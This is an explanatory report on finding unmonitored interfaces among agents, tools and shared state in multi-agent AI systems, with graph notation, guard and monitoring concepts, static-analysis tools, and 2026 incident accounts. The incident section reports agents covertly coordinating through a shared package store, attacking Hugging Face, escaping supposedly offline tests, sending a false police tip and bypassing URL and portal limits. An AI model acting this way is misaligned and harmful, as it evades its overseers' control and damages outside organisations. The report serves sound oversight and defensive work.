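# Locating unmonitored interfaces between models, tools and sub-agents in multi-agent AI systems

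## What is an interface in a multi-agent AI system, and when is it unmonitored?

A multi-agent AI system is software in which several agents split a task and act on the outside world to complete it. An *agent* is a program in which a language model chooses the next step, and it can act through *tools*, meaning any function, service or database that it can call. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, written for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) call the rest of the program *scaffolding*, which is the code that turns the model's text into actions, feeds the results back and keeps some memory between steps. They exclude pipelines in which a programmer has fixed the order of the steps in advance, even if a language model performs every step.

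Such systems often grow department by department. In an example from Reid and colleagues, an agent that processes new hires has to coordinate with an IT agent that sets up access and a finance agent that sets up pay. A company can easily list its agents, but the connections between them are harder to list, and someone has to identify those connections before anyone can ask who monitors them.

### A refund passes through the system

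Suppose an online shop uses agents to handle complaints, and a customer writes that her kettle arrived broken. Her message goes to an *orchestrator*, the agent or program that divides a task and assigns the parts. The orchestrator asks a refund agent to handle the money and a letter agent to write the reply. Both are *sub-agents*, meaning they receive their tasks from another agent. All three send their text to the same language model, which another company hosts, and act on its output. The refund agent looks up the order through a payments server, which in turn contacts a card processor. The refund is large enough that an employee has to approve it. Afterwards the refund agent records the outcome in a notes file, which the letter agent reads before drafting the apology.

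The notes file is *shared state*, which means any memory, file or session that one agent writes and another reads. The refund agent never sends the letter agent a message, but whatever it writes in the file can end up in the letter. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder warned that every mechanism shared between users of a time-sharing computer, especially one with shared variables, is a potential path for information between them.

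The payments server probably uses the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), a common standard that lets agents find and call tools on separate servers. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). Its main developer kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release post of 28 July. In MCP's terms, the shop's application is the host, which runs one or more clients that connect to servers. The current Model Context Protocol (2026) specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and call them based on its own understanding of the task. So the programmers who wrote the refund agent may not know which of the available tools it will use.

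An *interface* is a connection that lets one component pass data, instructions or control to another, even if it has never been used. The refund contains six kinds of interface.

- Agent to model: the prompt goes out, and the text that determines the agent's next step comes back.
- Agent to tool: the refund agent's calls to the payments server. Checks most often sit here in existing systems, according to Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, because a tool call already has a definite programming boundary to attach them to.
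- Agent to agent: the orchestrator's assignments and the sub-agents' replies.
- Agent to shared state: the notes file.
- Tool server to another service: the payments server's request to the card processor. From the refund agent's side this is invisible; it made one call and got one answer.
- Agent to human approver: a request goes to the employee, and a yes or no comes back. The employee judges the refund by whatever the request happens to include.

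### The system as a graph

Each component is a node in a graph, each interface is an arrow, and *E* is the set of arrows. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) uses nearly the same notation, a graph *G* = (*V*, *E*) in which *V* is the set of agents or services and *E* is the set of directed calls between them. Here, *E* also includes shared files and human approvals, where no agent calls another.

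An interface can be monitored in one direction and unmonitored in the other. Someone who reads everything the refund agent sends to the payments server still hasn't seen what the server returns, and returned text can steer an agent. The first of seven threats Tallam lists is that an agent may treat a retrieved document or a tool's output as a trusted instruction.

Excluding the customer, the refund example has eight nodes and eighteen arrows. Six arrows represent the text that the three agents exchange with the model, and four connect the orchestrator with its two sub-agents. The refund agent has two arrows with the payments server and two with the employee. Two more connect the payments server with the card processor. Of the last two, one runs into the notes file and one runs out of it.

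A *monitored interface* is one whose traffic the system records and a person or program reviews, with the ability to act on what turns up. Call the set of these *M*. The gap is then

$$E \setminus M,$$

the interfaces in *E* that are not in *M*. If the shop's staff review the orchestrator's traffic with its sub-agents and the refund agent's traffic with the payments server, *M* has six members and twelve arrows remain.

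That subtraction would be the end of the matter if anybody had *E*. What a team actually has is a smaller set *K* of the interfaces it knows about. Nobody reviews traffic on an interface that nobody knows exists, so *M* lies inside *K*, and the gap splits into two parts:

$$E \setminus M = (E \setminus K) \cup (K \setminus M).$$

A spreadsheet can list the known interfaces that are unmonitored (*K* ∖ *M*), but record-keeping alone can't find the interfaces that exist without being known (*E* ∖ *K*). The small refund example has eight nodes, so there are 8 × 7 = 56 possible directed connections between them. A complete map therefore consists of 18 connections and 38 claims that no connection exists, and the claims of absence are harder to support. All this assumes that the list of nodes is complete, which it may not be.

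### Unknown, unrecorded, unreviewed

An interface can fall outside *M* for three different reasons, and money spent on the wrong one achieves nothing.

An interface may be unmonitored because nobody knows it exists. Suppose a developer gave two sub-agents the same working folder to save time, and they began using a notes file there that nobody had planned or put on a diagram. Saltzer and Schroeder explained that mistaken access paths go unnoticed because ordinary use does not exercise them. They concluded that a protection mechanism must be inspected line by line and should therefore be small. The notes file is worse in one respect, because the agents use it every day and still nobody notices. Finding an unknown interface requires searching the code and configuration or examining the behaviour of the running system.

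An interface may be known but unrecorded. Everyone at the shop knows that the payments server contacts a card processor, because there is a contract, but the shop's own records stop at the server. The remedy is instrumentation, code that records what passes through the interface. MCP has been moving that way. A Model Context Protocol (2026) post on the July release describes a *trace*, a linked record of the steps taken for one task, that continues into whatever the server calls downstream and appears as a single tree. The shop gets that tree only if whoever runs the server emits the server's part of the trace.

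An interface can also be partly recorded. Since July, MCP requests over HTTP have carried the tool's name in a header, so that a gateway can route them without reading the body. A gateway that logs only headers will record a call to the refund tool but not the amount. Another change in the same release makes interfaces easier to map, though probably unintentionally. The protocol no longer keeps sessions, and a server that needs to remember something between calls can issue a handle, which the model passes back as an argument. A log of arguments would therefore show which calls use the same stored state, a link that a session would have hidden.

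An interface may also be unmonitored because nobody reviews its records. The system stores the prompts of all three agents for thirty days, then deletes them unread. Recording more makes this worse because it leaves more to review. The interface needs a reviewer with time, some idea of what to look for, and the authority to stop something. Saltzer and Schroeder made a modest version of this point about the record many computers of their day kept of when each file was last used. They thought it might help expose unauthorised use if it was tamperproof and the system reported it to the file's owner. Many systems keep such a record but don't report it.

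A team with unread logs may conclude that it needs a reviewer when it first needs better logs. Tallam describes a condition called audit opacity, in which nobody can reconstruct what an agent did, on whose authority and with which data, because the logs are unstructured or incomplete. A reviewer cannot help until the team changes how it records this information.

Successful searches also tend to make the figures look worse for a while. When somebody finds the notes file, its two arrows move from *E* ∖ *K* to *K* ∖ *M*, so the list of known gaps grows by two even though the system has not changed.

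### Monitoring and guarding

A *guard* is a check that can block an action, change it or hold it for approval before it happens. The employee who approves refunds is a guard, and so is a rule that rejects any refund larger than the original payment. An interface can have a guard without being monitored, and vice versa.

Suppose the employee clicks "approve" in a pop-up window and the window closes. The approval step acted as a guard, but a week later nobody can find out who approved the refund or what the request looked like. Now suppose the shop instead logs every refund in full and an analyst reads the log on Fridays. The interface is monitored, but a wrong refund on Monday still goes through. Saltzer and Schroeder compared a record without a guard to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can easily get in, but the next person to use the cabinet will see the damage.

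In its March 2025 version, the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification recommends that clients ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and, separately, that they log tool use for audit. Both are recommendations, so a developer can follow one and ignore the other. The current version still recommends that a human be able to refuse a tool call, but lets the developer choose the form of the interaction. It also adds a way for the server to answer a call with a request for input, after which the client repeats the call with the user's answer attached. Supabase, a database company, wants to use this to confirm queries that would delete data. This is a good guard, but the client and server may not keep a record of the answer. The same release deprecates the protocol's own logging feature, so new systems have to get their records by other means.

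Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a specification for a program that sits between agents and tool servers, applies an allow-and-deny list, an approval workflow and an audit entry as separate steps on the same connection. The list of permitted tools is empty by default, and an empty list allows every tool. Someone who installs the gateway and never fills in the list has a record of each call but no restriction by tool name. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the opposite default, no access until someone grants it, because a mistake then shows up quickly as a refusal.

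Teams often run a new guard in observation mode first, which makes it easy to confuse observing actions with blocking them. *ZeroGate* (2026), a design for a gate that agents' actions must pass, calls this shadow deployment, in which the gate records what it would have decided but lets everything through. This exposes missing connections and wrong mappings, but it cannot show that the gate prevents anything.

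The difference matters more when an action can't be undone. Tallam identifies the moment a tool call crosses the system's boundary as the last point at which blocking is enough; after that, someone has to compensate for an effect that already exists. A Friday review may be adequate for a draft letter, but it can only record an irreversible transfer after the fact. On a careful map, each arrow therefore has separate marks for monitoring and guarding. An interface with a guard but no reviewed record still belongs to *E* ∖ *M*, though it may be less urgent than one with neither.

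### Complete mediation

The classical standard for guards is *complete mediation*, one of eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's paper: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They describe a wall around each thing worth protecting, with one door and a guard at the door. They added that the principle requires considering the whole system, including start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. In the shop, that includes what the payments server does with half-finished refunds after a crash.

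Checking every access is difficult because a check is of little use until someone has established that no access can bypass it. In Saltzer and Schroeder's simplest example, the hardware guarantees this by checking each memory reference against a single register, which holds the limits of what the running program may touch. Nobody needs to list the accesses, because none can take another route. An agent that can run commands, open network connections and write files has no such checkpoint unless someone builds one around it.

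*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which proposes a checkpoint for agents' tool calls, states that mediation is complete only if the agent has no other way to act, and that isolation has to ensure this. A designer can therefore either list all the routes and check each one, or isolate the agent so that only one route remains. Isolation is better where possible, but the designer still needs a map, because saying that one route remains is a claim that *E* contains no other arrow out of the agent. *ZeroGate* recommends testing that claim on the live system. It also counts retries and background jobs among the routes that a gate must cover, and insists that operators exclude uncovered routes from any claim of coverage.

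*Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a gateway for agents' tool calls, shows how a wrong list of interfaces can lead to a false coverage claim. Its first version claimed 123 paths from agent to system, with checks on all of them. The author later rebuilt the program that lists the paths, counted 59, found checks on 43 (about 73%), and withdrew the claim in print. Most coverage claims don't include a list of paths that a reader could recount.

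### Why safe agents can make an unsafe system

Complete mediation, even when achieved, checks one access at a time, so it can miss harm that results from a path through the graph rather than a single arrow. In Tallam's standard example, an agent is allowed both to read a confidential document and to send messages outside the company. It reads the document, then messages someone outside. Each action passes its check, but together they let confidential material leave the company.

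One repair is to compute permissions along the path as well. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* gives a chain of agents π = (*v*₀, …, *v*ₖ) only those tools that every member of the chain may use:

$$T(\pi) = \bigcap_{\ell=0}^{k} T_{v_\ell}.$$

If the orchestrator may only read orders, while the refund agent may read orders and pay refunds, then a task that reaches the refund agent through the orchestrator carries only permission to read. Tallam uses the same intersection and criticizes existing systems for usually checking only the most recent caller. The rule works only if the map shows the task's true path. If an instruction reaches the letter agent through a notes file that is missing from the map, the intersection leaves out the refund agent's limits, which makes the calculated permissions wrong even at known interfaces.

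Permissions are only part of the problem. Reid and colleagues argue that agents that are safe individually are not necessarily safe together, and in several of their examples no agent exceeds its authority. In one, an agent managing an electricity grid during a blackout tells a public-communications agent that a substation is "now stable", meaning that it is out of immediate danger but still fragile. The second agent takes this to mean that the substation has been repaired, and announces that residents may use power normally. Demand surges and the substation fails again. Each agent would probably pass if tested alone, because the fault lies in the message between them. A monitor that checked only whether the message was well formed and came from an authorised sender would have let it through. Recording that interface helps only if the reviewer knows what "stable" means in both departments.

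In other examples, an error spreads along a chain of agents. A forecasting agent misreads a chart and reports 105,000 units instead of 10,500, and the purchasing, production and logistics agents each accept the number and commit money based on it. Agents can also be connected through a shared model. Five fraud-detection agents, all variants of one base model, miss the same new scheme, and their agreement looks like confirmation. On a map that omits the arrows from agents to models, the five look like independent checks.

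These illustrations are invented, and Reid and colleagues do not estimate how often such failures occur. Their argument holds without an estimate, because a single plausible counterexample is enough reason not to rely on the universal claim that safe parts guarantee a safe whole. They also assume the easy case, in which a single organisation controls how all its agents are set up.

One of their examples shows a limit of any list of interfaces. A retailer's forecasting agent predicts a 300% surge in demand for retro games consoles and tells two other agents. The inventory agent immediately orders a large number of consoles, and the pricing agent raises the price by 250%. Demand collapses as the stock arrives. Every message could have been recorded, reviewed and found correct, because the problem arose from the inventory and pricing agents never communicating, so *E* had no arrow between them.

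## What has gone wrong at interfaces that nobody was watching?

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that no human had set up. Around 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. This incident has the fullest public record of any in 2026. The figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Investigators from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, spent six days inside OpenAI reading the agents' messages and transcripts.

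### The package store

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. Each agent ran in a sandbox, a closed environment without direct internet access. Agents that write software need packages of other people's code, so OpenAI gave the sandboxes access to a shared internal package store, which ran on a product called Artifactory. Agents could also write to the store, and other agents could read what they wrote, as with the notes file in the refund example but on a much larger scale.

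According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran their first message board without breaking in, using a shared login that OpenAI had given them for fetching packages. The first post dates from 12 May, when an agent in a training run lacked a data file and asked others to upload it. METR reports that posting on the board agents set up in July required only the minimal permissions needed to install a package.

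Most agents had no reason to look for a message board, but some had tasks that could not be done. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and that these tasks (22%) made up 93% of those discussed on the board. A trial run on easy tasks might have shown nothing unusual in the package store.

The store also had an interface to the outside. It supplied packages so that the sandboxes would not have to contact public sources themselves, but agents found flaws in it that let them reach the internet through it. A diagram of the sandbox alone would not have shown this route, because the sandbox had no direct connection to the internet.

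### Seen in May, closed in July

The board went unnoticed for about two weeks. Around 26 May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using it and saw agents getting onto the internet. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the store as an improvised message board, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

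On 4 July the agents sent the store so much traffic that it stopped working. Responders investigating the outage found that somebody had taken administrator control of the store. They took it offline, brought up a new one, withdrew the shared login from new runs and blocked the flaws they had found. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still did not realise that a message board existed. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had a new board running on the new store.

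The repair was reasonable for a server that an intruder had compromised. But the new board did not depend on administrator control, so agents could still write to it and read from it after the repair.

The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face caught it and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's systems set off another investigation, and on 20 July the two companies compared their findings and saw that they were looking at the same stolen credentials. By then 69 days had passed since the first message and 12 since the second board opened. Axios described this as a failure to act on several warnings (*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before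 Hugging Face breach*, 2026), and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The events of 27 June do not fit any of the three types of gap. The traffic left enough of a record to trace, and people who could have acted looked at it and judged it harmless enough to continue. They evidently did not see conversation between isolated agents as a reason to stop.

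A map that recorded permissions could have revealed the interface beforehand. It would show one arrow into the store and one arrow out for each of the 1,200 agents, or 2,400 arrows in total. Together, those arrows connect every agent to every other, making 1,200 × 1,199 = 1,438,800 directed pairs that OpenAI believed to be separate. A map that listed the store only as a tool for fetching packages would have missed all of them. The outward connection was also part of the design, although no map can list flaws that nobody has discovered. After 26 May, however, OpenAI no longer needed a map to find the interface, because somebody had seen it, but that knowledge did not reach the people who rebuilt the store.

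OpenAI's automated monitoring of its models' reasoning had concentrated on internal coding work, and the company has since extended it to training and evaluation runs. It claims that the current monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since the agents discussed the board openly in their reasoning, but OpenAI is evaluating its own monitor on an incident whose details it already knows.

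METR's investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July and did not examine OpenAI's detection and response, so OpenAI is the only source for the dates on which its staff noticed things. METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board for that week. There was far too much to read, so METR delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It found errors in their work and expects that others remain. The board's existence and size are well established, but any breakdown of what the agents discussed is less certain.

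### Tests that were supposed to be offline

After OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for similar cases. It found six runs, from three incidents, in which Claude had reached the internet and entered the systems of real organisations, according to a client alert by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The models were taking cybersecurity tests, and their instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access. The environment was in fact online, which Anthropic blames on a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner, and the models treated real companies as part of the exercise.

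The incidents ran from April to July, according to Freedom Bunker's *Claude Calls The Cops* (2026), but this is a repost of a hostile article from the finance blog ZeroHedge, so its dates deserve some caution. By those dates, the earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Missed Fourth Claude Network Breakout* reports that the first search missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic disclosed it in September. By then the search had grown to 481 million transcripts, the figure in the headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

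This interface was unknown, even though the system's transcripts had recorded its use all along. Nobody had searched them for signs of internet access because the environment was supposed to have none.

A map drawn from the project's documents would have repeated the error, because they described the environment as offline. Trying to contact any outside address from inside the environment would have revealed the error. Asking the models would have been less reliable, since Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, according to a later assessment by Anthropic.

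In a similar incident in May, Google's Gemini model broke into three real companies during a third party's capture-the-flag test, an exercise in which the model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to Freedom Bunker, the public learned of it on 18 September. The Next Web also mentions a Meta model that hacked a real company during a safety test, but gives too little detail to classify the gap. Outside testers were involved in the Anthropic and Google incidents, but two companies are too few to tell whether incidents cluster where one organisation's responsibility ends.

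Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and that in this case the internet access was deliberate. According to Freedom Bunker, the runs took place from 25 to 28 July, and the institute published its findings on 4 August, at most ten days after the actions. The institute already knew that the connection was open, so a map of interfaces would not have given it any new information.

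### Agents that were allowed online

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, had to invent and perform sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide, with a form for tips. The model submitted a tip saying that it remembered someone matching the description near a street named on the page. The page did not describe a suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The model's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms.

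According to the police, as reported in AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent, and told them on 7 October, after 81 days. Anthropic says it told them on 8 October. The department's website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the police found the tip in their records only after Anthropic had told them about it. Both organisations therefore held a copy of the tip for more than two months without noticing it.

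Everyone involved in the test knew that the model could use the web, and the transcripts recorded what it did there, but there was a gap in reviewing them. A map made beforehand would have shown an arrow from the agent to the open internet, but not the police department, because the test chose its pages at random. A more careful map could have marked that data flows both ways along that arrow. An agent that can press "submit" can write to the web as well as read it, though people tend to describe web access as reading, and the submit step would have been the place for a guard.

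OpenAI had a similar case on 26 May. Its research runs could get web content through an approved caching service, and agents used that service to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no link between this and the July attack.

Anthropic began its search in July with cybersecurity tests in which the internet was supposed to be off, and only later extended it to search tests on live websites, internal use of Claude and training environments, according to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026). Starting with the cybersecurity tests made sense because an unexpected connection is more alarming than a planned one, but it meant that nobody systematically checked the planned connections until the autumn.

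The false tip was one of several cases that Anthropic made public on 9 October. In another, Anthropic had given a research model a mock-up of a government form to practise on. The mock-up did not load, or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form instead, as Search Engine Journal reports. Anthropic's agents also sent 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department website, none of which were processed, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, which cites Bloomberg. A map made beforehand could have helped here. An agent that practises on a copy and can browse the web can also reach the original, so the map should have an arrow to it.

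Some of these cases arose outside formal testing. During an Anthropic researcher's ordinary work, Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the fee. Freedom Bunker reports that several models used link-shortening services to get around Anthropic's limit on the length of web addresses, and that the operator of one service noticed and wrote to the company. The limit was a safeguard, and a map of the fetching tool would probably have left out this way around it.

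Anthropic has cut off internet access in all its internal testing until it has confirmed that its monitoring catches such behaviour. Removing the interface is safer than monitoring it, but tests that need live websites cannot run in the meantime.

Of the victims with known dates, the Australian government waited longest to learn what had happened. According to Freedom Bunker's dates, an OpenAI research agent got around blocks on a government portal for Medicare statistics on 18 June, and the government heard about it 84 days later, on 10 September. OpenAI apologised that month. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) calls it the first known case of an AI agent exploiting a government website. OpenAI must have found out before it told anyone, so the incident took at most 84 days to discover. The interface was again an agent's connection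 to a public website, so a map might have shown that the agent could reach government sites, but probably not that it could reach this portal.

Outsiders can sometimes see such traffic too. The Insider reports that Transluce, an independent research lab, recorded a failed attack on a US Education Department website by agents that were presumably OpenAI's.

### Why the cases give no rate

These incidents became public because somebody found them and somebody was willing to disclose them. After the first two announcements, Lowenstein Sandler warned that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". The later disclosures don't establish one either, partly because one disclosure prompted the search that led to the next. The burst of announcements from July to October could mean that incidents became more frequent or that companies began to read old transcripts.

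Two of the cases do include the total number of runs, but their rates measure different things, so a single figure would mean little. Anthropic's first search found six affected runs among 141,006, about 0.004%. That rate covers only the escapes the search detected from an environment that was supposed to be offline, and the search missed the January incident. The UK institute, if Freedom Bunker has the numbers right, found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, about 8%, by models that had internet access from the start. Neither rate applies to a company that uses agents to process refunds.

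The delays are biased as well. Let *D* be the time between an incident and its discovery, *t* the date of the incident and *T* today's date. An incident can appear on a list today only if *D* ≤ *T* − *t*, so the average delay on the list is too short:

$$E[D \mid D \le T-t] \le E[D].$$

By 10 October, the longest delay anyone could have recorded for an incident on 18 July was 84 days. Any earlier incident that is still undiscovered is missing from every list and has already gone unnoticed for longer than that.

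Almost all the known cases also come from companies that build the models, keep enormous numbers of transcripts and can pay to search them. A firm that deletes its agents' prompts after thirty days could not have found the false tip on day 72. A notification rule may also increase the number of disclosures, even if the agents behave no worse. US officials announced on 9 October that AI companies must notify the parties affected by such incidents, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

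Where the date of discovery is unknown, the delays in the table run to notification or publication, so they are upper limits.

| Incident | Interface | Type of gap | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first message board | Agents to shared package store | Unknown, then seen by some staff and left open | About 14 days to first sighting |
| OpenAI, second message board | Agents to rebuilt package store | Unknown to those leading the response | 11 days to the alert that led to it |
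| Anthropic, three cybersecurity incidents | Test environment to internet | Unknown; transcripts recorded but unreviewed | About three months for the earliest |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | Test environment to internet | Unknown; missed by the first search | About eight months to disclosure |
| Google, capture-the-flag test | Test environment to real companies | Unclear | About four months to publication |
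| UK AI Security Institute test | Agent to open internet | None; known and reviewed | At most 10 days to publication |
| Anthropic, false police tip | Agent to public web form | Known and recorded, but unreviewed | 72 days to discovery, 81 to notification |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | Agent to public website | Unclear | At most 84 days |

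## What can be mapped from code and configuration before the system runs?

A system's source code and configuration files describe many of its interfaces before it runs. *Static analysis* means examining those files without running the program, and the interfaces it recovers make up a *code map*. *Agents as Software* (2026), a research agenda for making agents more reliable, lists prompts, tool descriptions, policies, memory settings and workflow structure among the things to examine. A code map can include connections that have never been used, which a log of past activity cannot. For example, if the refund agent can close customer accounts but has never done so, only the files will show that it can.

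### Why ordinary dependency tools miss agents

Programmers have long had tools that map conventional software. A call graph has an arrow from function *f* to function *g* if the code of *f* contains a call to *g*. A data-flow analysis follows a value from one variable to the next. In both, each link corresponds to a particular place in the code.

Connections between agents often have no such place. *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a program of about 25 lines. The program opens a session called ResearchMem, which stores what happens so that later steps can use it. It defines a web search tool and registers an email tool on an MCP server, with the setting `require_approval="always"`. It then creates two agents, OpsAgent, which has the email tool, and ResearchAgent, which has the search tool and can hand work to OpsAgent. Finally, it starts ResearchAgent with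 the session attached and asks the agent to search for recent updates and notify Alice by email.

The programmer connects ResearchAgent to OpsAgent, and OpsAgent to the email tool, through two arguments supplied when creating the agents, `handoffs=[handoff(agent=ops_agent)]` and `tools=[send_email]`. The program contains no direct call from ResearchAgent to OpsAgent or from OpsAgent to the email tool. The `handoff(...)` call only registers a possible transfer with the framework, which starts OpsAgent later if the language model's output requests it. A call graph would therefore show that the program creates some agents and runs one of them, but not that a web search can end in an outgoing email.

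Some connections are described only in plain English. An *agent skill* is a package of reusable instructions for an agent, and those instructions may depend on another skill, a software package or an online service. In *Skills Are Not Islands*, Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a tool that looks for such dependencies in the text, and it did substantially better than tools that list software packages. They ran it on more than 1.43 million skills. Skills that reused other skills also brought in packages that the usual inventory missed.

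### From source code to a graph

Wang and colleagues' analyser, AgentFlow, reads Python programs written with any of five agent frameworks, which are libraries of ready-made code for agents, tools and handoffs. The five are the OpenAI Agents SDK, LangChain/LangGraph, CrewAI, LlamaIndex and Semantic Kernel. AgentFlow has rules for 143 of the frameworks' constructs, such as the command that creates an agent or the marker that turns a function into a tool.

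It starts by finding those constructs in the code and working out what each name refers to. OpsAgent's tool list contains only the name `send_email`, so AgentFlow has to trace that name back to the MCP tool and its approval setting. This is easy in 25 lines but harder in a real project, where the definition may be in another file and have passed through several variables. Once it has resolved the names, AgentFlow writes down short facts in a common format, whichever framework the code uses. The example yields these, among others:

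- Transfer(ResearchAgent, OpsAgent)
- Call(OpsAgent, SendEmail)
- BranchIf(ApprovalPolicy, SendEmail)
- InterAgentMsg(ResearchAgent, OpsAgent)
- WriteState(ResearchAgent, ResearchMem)

AgentFlow next combines the facts, first within each agent and then between agents. Within OpsAgent, the Call and BranchIf facts form a route to the email tool that passes through the approval policy. Between agents, AgentFlow adds the transfers and messages, along with paths through shared state. If agent *a*₁ writes to a memory object *s* and agent *a*₂ reads from it, AgentFlow adds the path *a*₁ → *s* → *a*₂.

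The result is three graphs with the same nodes, which can be agents, prompts, models, tools and other capabilities, memory, or control policies. The component graph is undirected and shows what belongs to what, for example that OpsAgent uses a particular model. The control-flow graph shows which agent or tool can run next. The data-flow graph shows where information can travel, which can include places control never reaches, such as a shared session.

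If the shop had built its refund system with one of the five frameworks, AgentFlow's graphs could directly represent six of the eighteen arrows, the four between the orchestrator and its sub-agents and the two between the refund agent and the payments server. The six arrows between agents and the model would become three undirected edges, because the data-flow graph has no arrows to or from models. The employee would appear as a control policy on the way to the payments tool. The notes file would appear if it were a memory object supplied by the framework, but probably not if it were a plain file that a tool function opens, since AgentFlow does not analyse the inside of tool functions. The payments server's two arrows with the card processor would be missing because they are in the server's code, not the shop's.

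### Listing routes without a guard

The control-flow graph is useful for finding missing guards, because Wang and colleagues build it from a set of triples:

$$T \subseteq A \times (G \cup \{\bot\}) \times (A \cup C).$$

Here *A* is the set of agents, *G* the set of control policies and *C* the set of capabilities, mostly tools. The triple (*a*, *g*, *t*) means that agent *a* can pass control to target *t* through policy *g*. If there is no policy in between, the triple is (*a*, ⊥, *t*). The example program has three triples:

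- (ResearchAgent, ⊥, WebSearch)
- (ResearchAgent, ⊥, OpsAgent)
- (OpsAgent, ApprovalPolicy, SendEmail)

A team that has decided which tools are sensitive, say a set *S* ⊆ *C*, can therefore ask for every agent that reaches one of them directly without a guard:

$$U = \{(a,t) \mid (a,\bot,t) \in T,\ t \in S\}.$$

If the only sensitive tool is SendEmail, *U* is empty. If a developer later writes a second email function and gives it to ResearchAgent without an approval setting, the new tool belongs in *S*, and *U* then has one member.

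This query is an inference from the notation, and Wang and colleagues neither propose nor test it. Their security query looks for prompts that can influence the arguments of a sensitive tool. Its definition includes routes that pass through a guard, so the approved email tool would count as reachable.

The query has to use the triples, not the arrows that AgentFlow draws from them. AgentFlow converts (*a*, *g*, *t*) into two arrows, *a* → *g* and *g* → *t*. If one policy *g* guards both (*a*₁, *g*, *t*₁) and (*a*₂, *g*, *t*₂), the arrows also contain the path *a*₁ → *g* → *t*₂, which neither triple allows. A control policy can be a human approval, but it can also be a permission check or a rule about input format. A triple with a *g* therefore shows that some check exists, but someone still has to assess whether that check is adequate.

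*U* covers missing guards but not missing logs. AgentFlow has no node for a log or for a person who reads one, so it cannot be used to determine whether anyone will look at the emails that OpsAgent sends. The approved email tool is not in *U*, but it may well be in the monitoring gap, *E* ∖ *M*.

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) implements a similar check in working software. It extracts a workflow graph from programs written in LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen or Google ADK, deletes every human-approval step, and searches outward from the start. If the search still reaches a sensitive tool, there is a route to that tool without human approval. This check covers long routes through several agents, whereas *U* covers only single transfers. Another of its checks found that a workflow lacked a review after an email draft, a fault that ten randomly generated runs had missed because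 none of them took the faulty path.

Xavier and colleagues tested their tool on 18 workflows that they wrote themselves, partly to include known mistakes. Ten of the workflows had no human step, though the researchers concede that some of those arguably didn't need one. This shows that the tool can detect missing human steps, but not how common they are.

In LangGraph programs, the tool treats a step as human if its name contains the word "human". It would mistake an approval step called `manager_signoff` for a call to the language model and raise a false alarm. Worse, it would count a step called `humanize_reply`, in which a model makes a letter sound friendlier, as human approval and miss a real gap. Xavier and colleagues plan to use LangGraph's own markers for interruptions instead, which should be more reliable.

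### How much AgentFlow finds

Wang and colleagues collected 5,399 public projects from GitHub, about 71% of them in LangChain or LangGraph. They compared AgentFlow with two existing tools on a sample of 60 projects, 20 from each of the three frameworks that all the tools support. One, Agent-Wiz, has parsers for ten frameworks and extracts agents, tools and the transitions between agents, according to Repello's *Agent Wiz* project page. The other, Agentic Radar, draws a graph of agents, tools and external components, according to SPLX's *Introducing Agentic Radar*. Both mainly parse the code's syntax, while AgentFlow does more to work out what the names in the code refer to.

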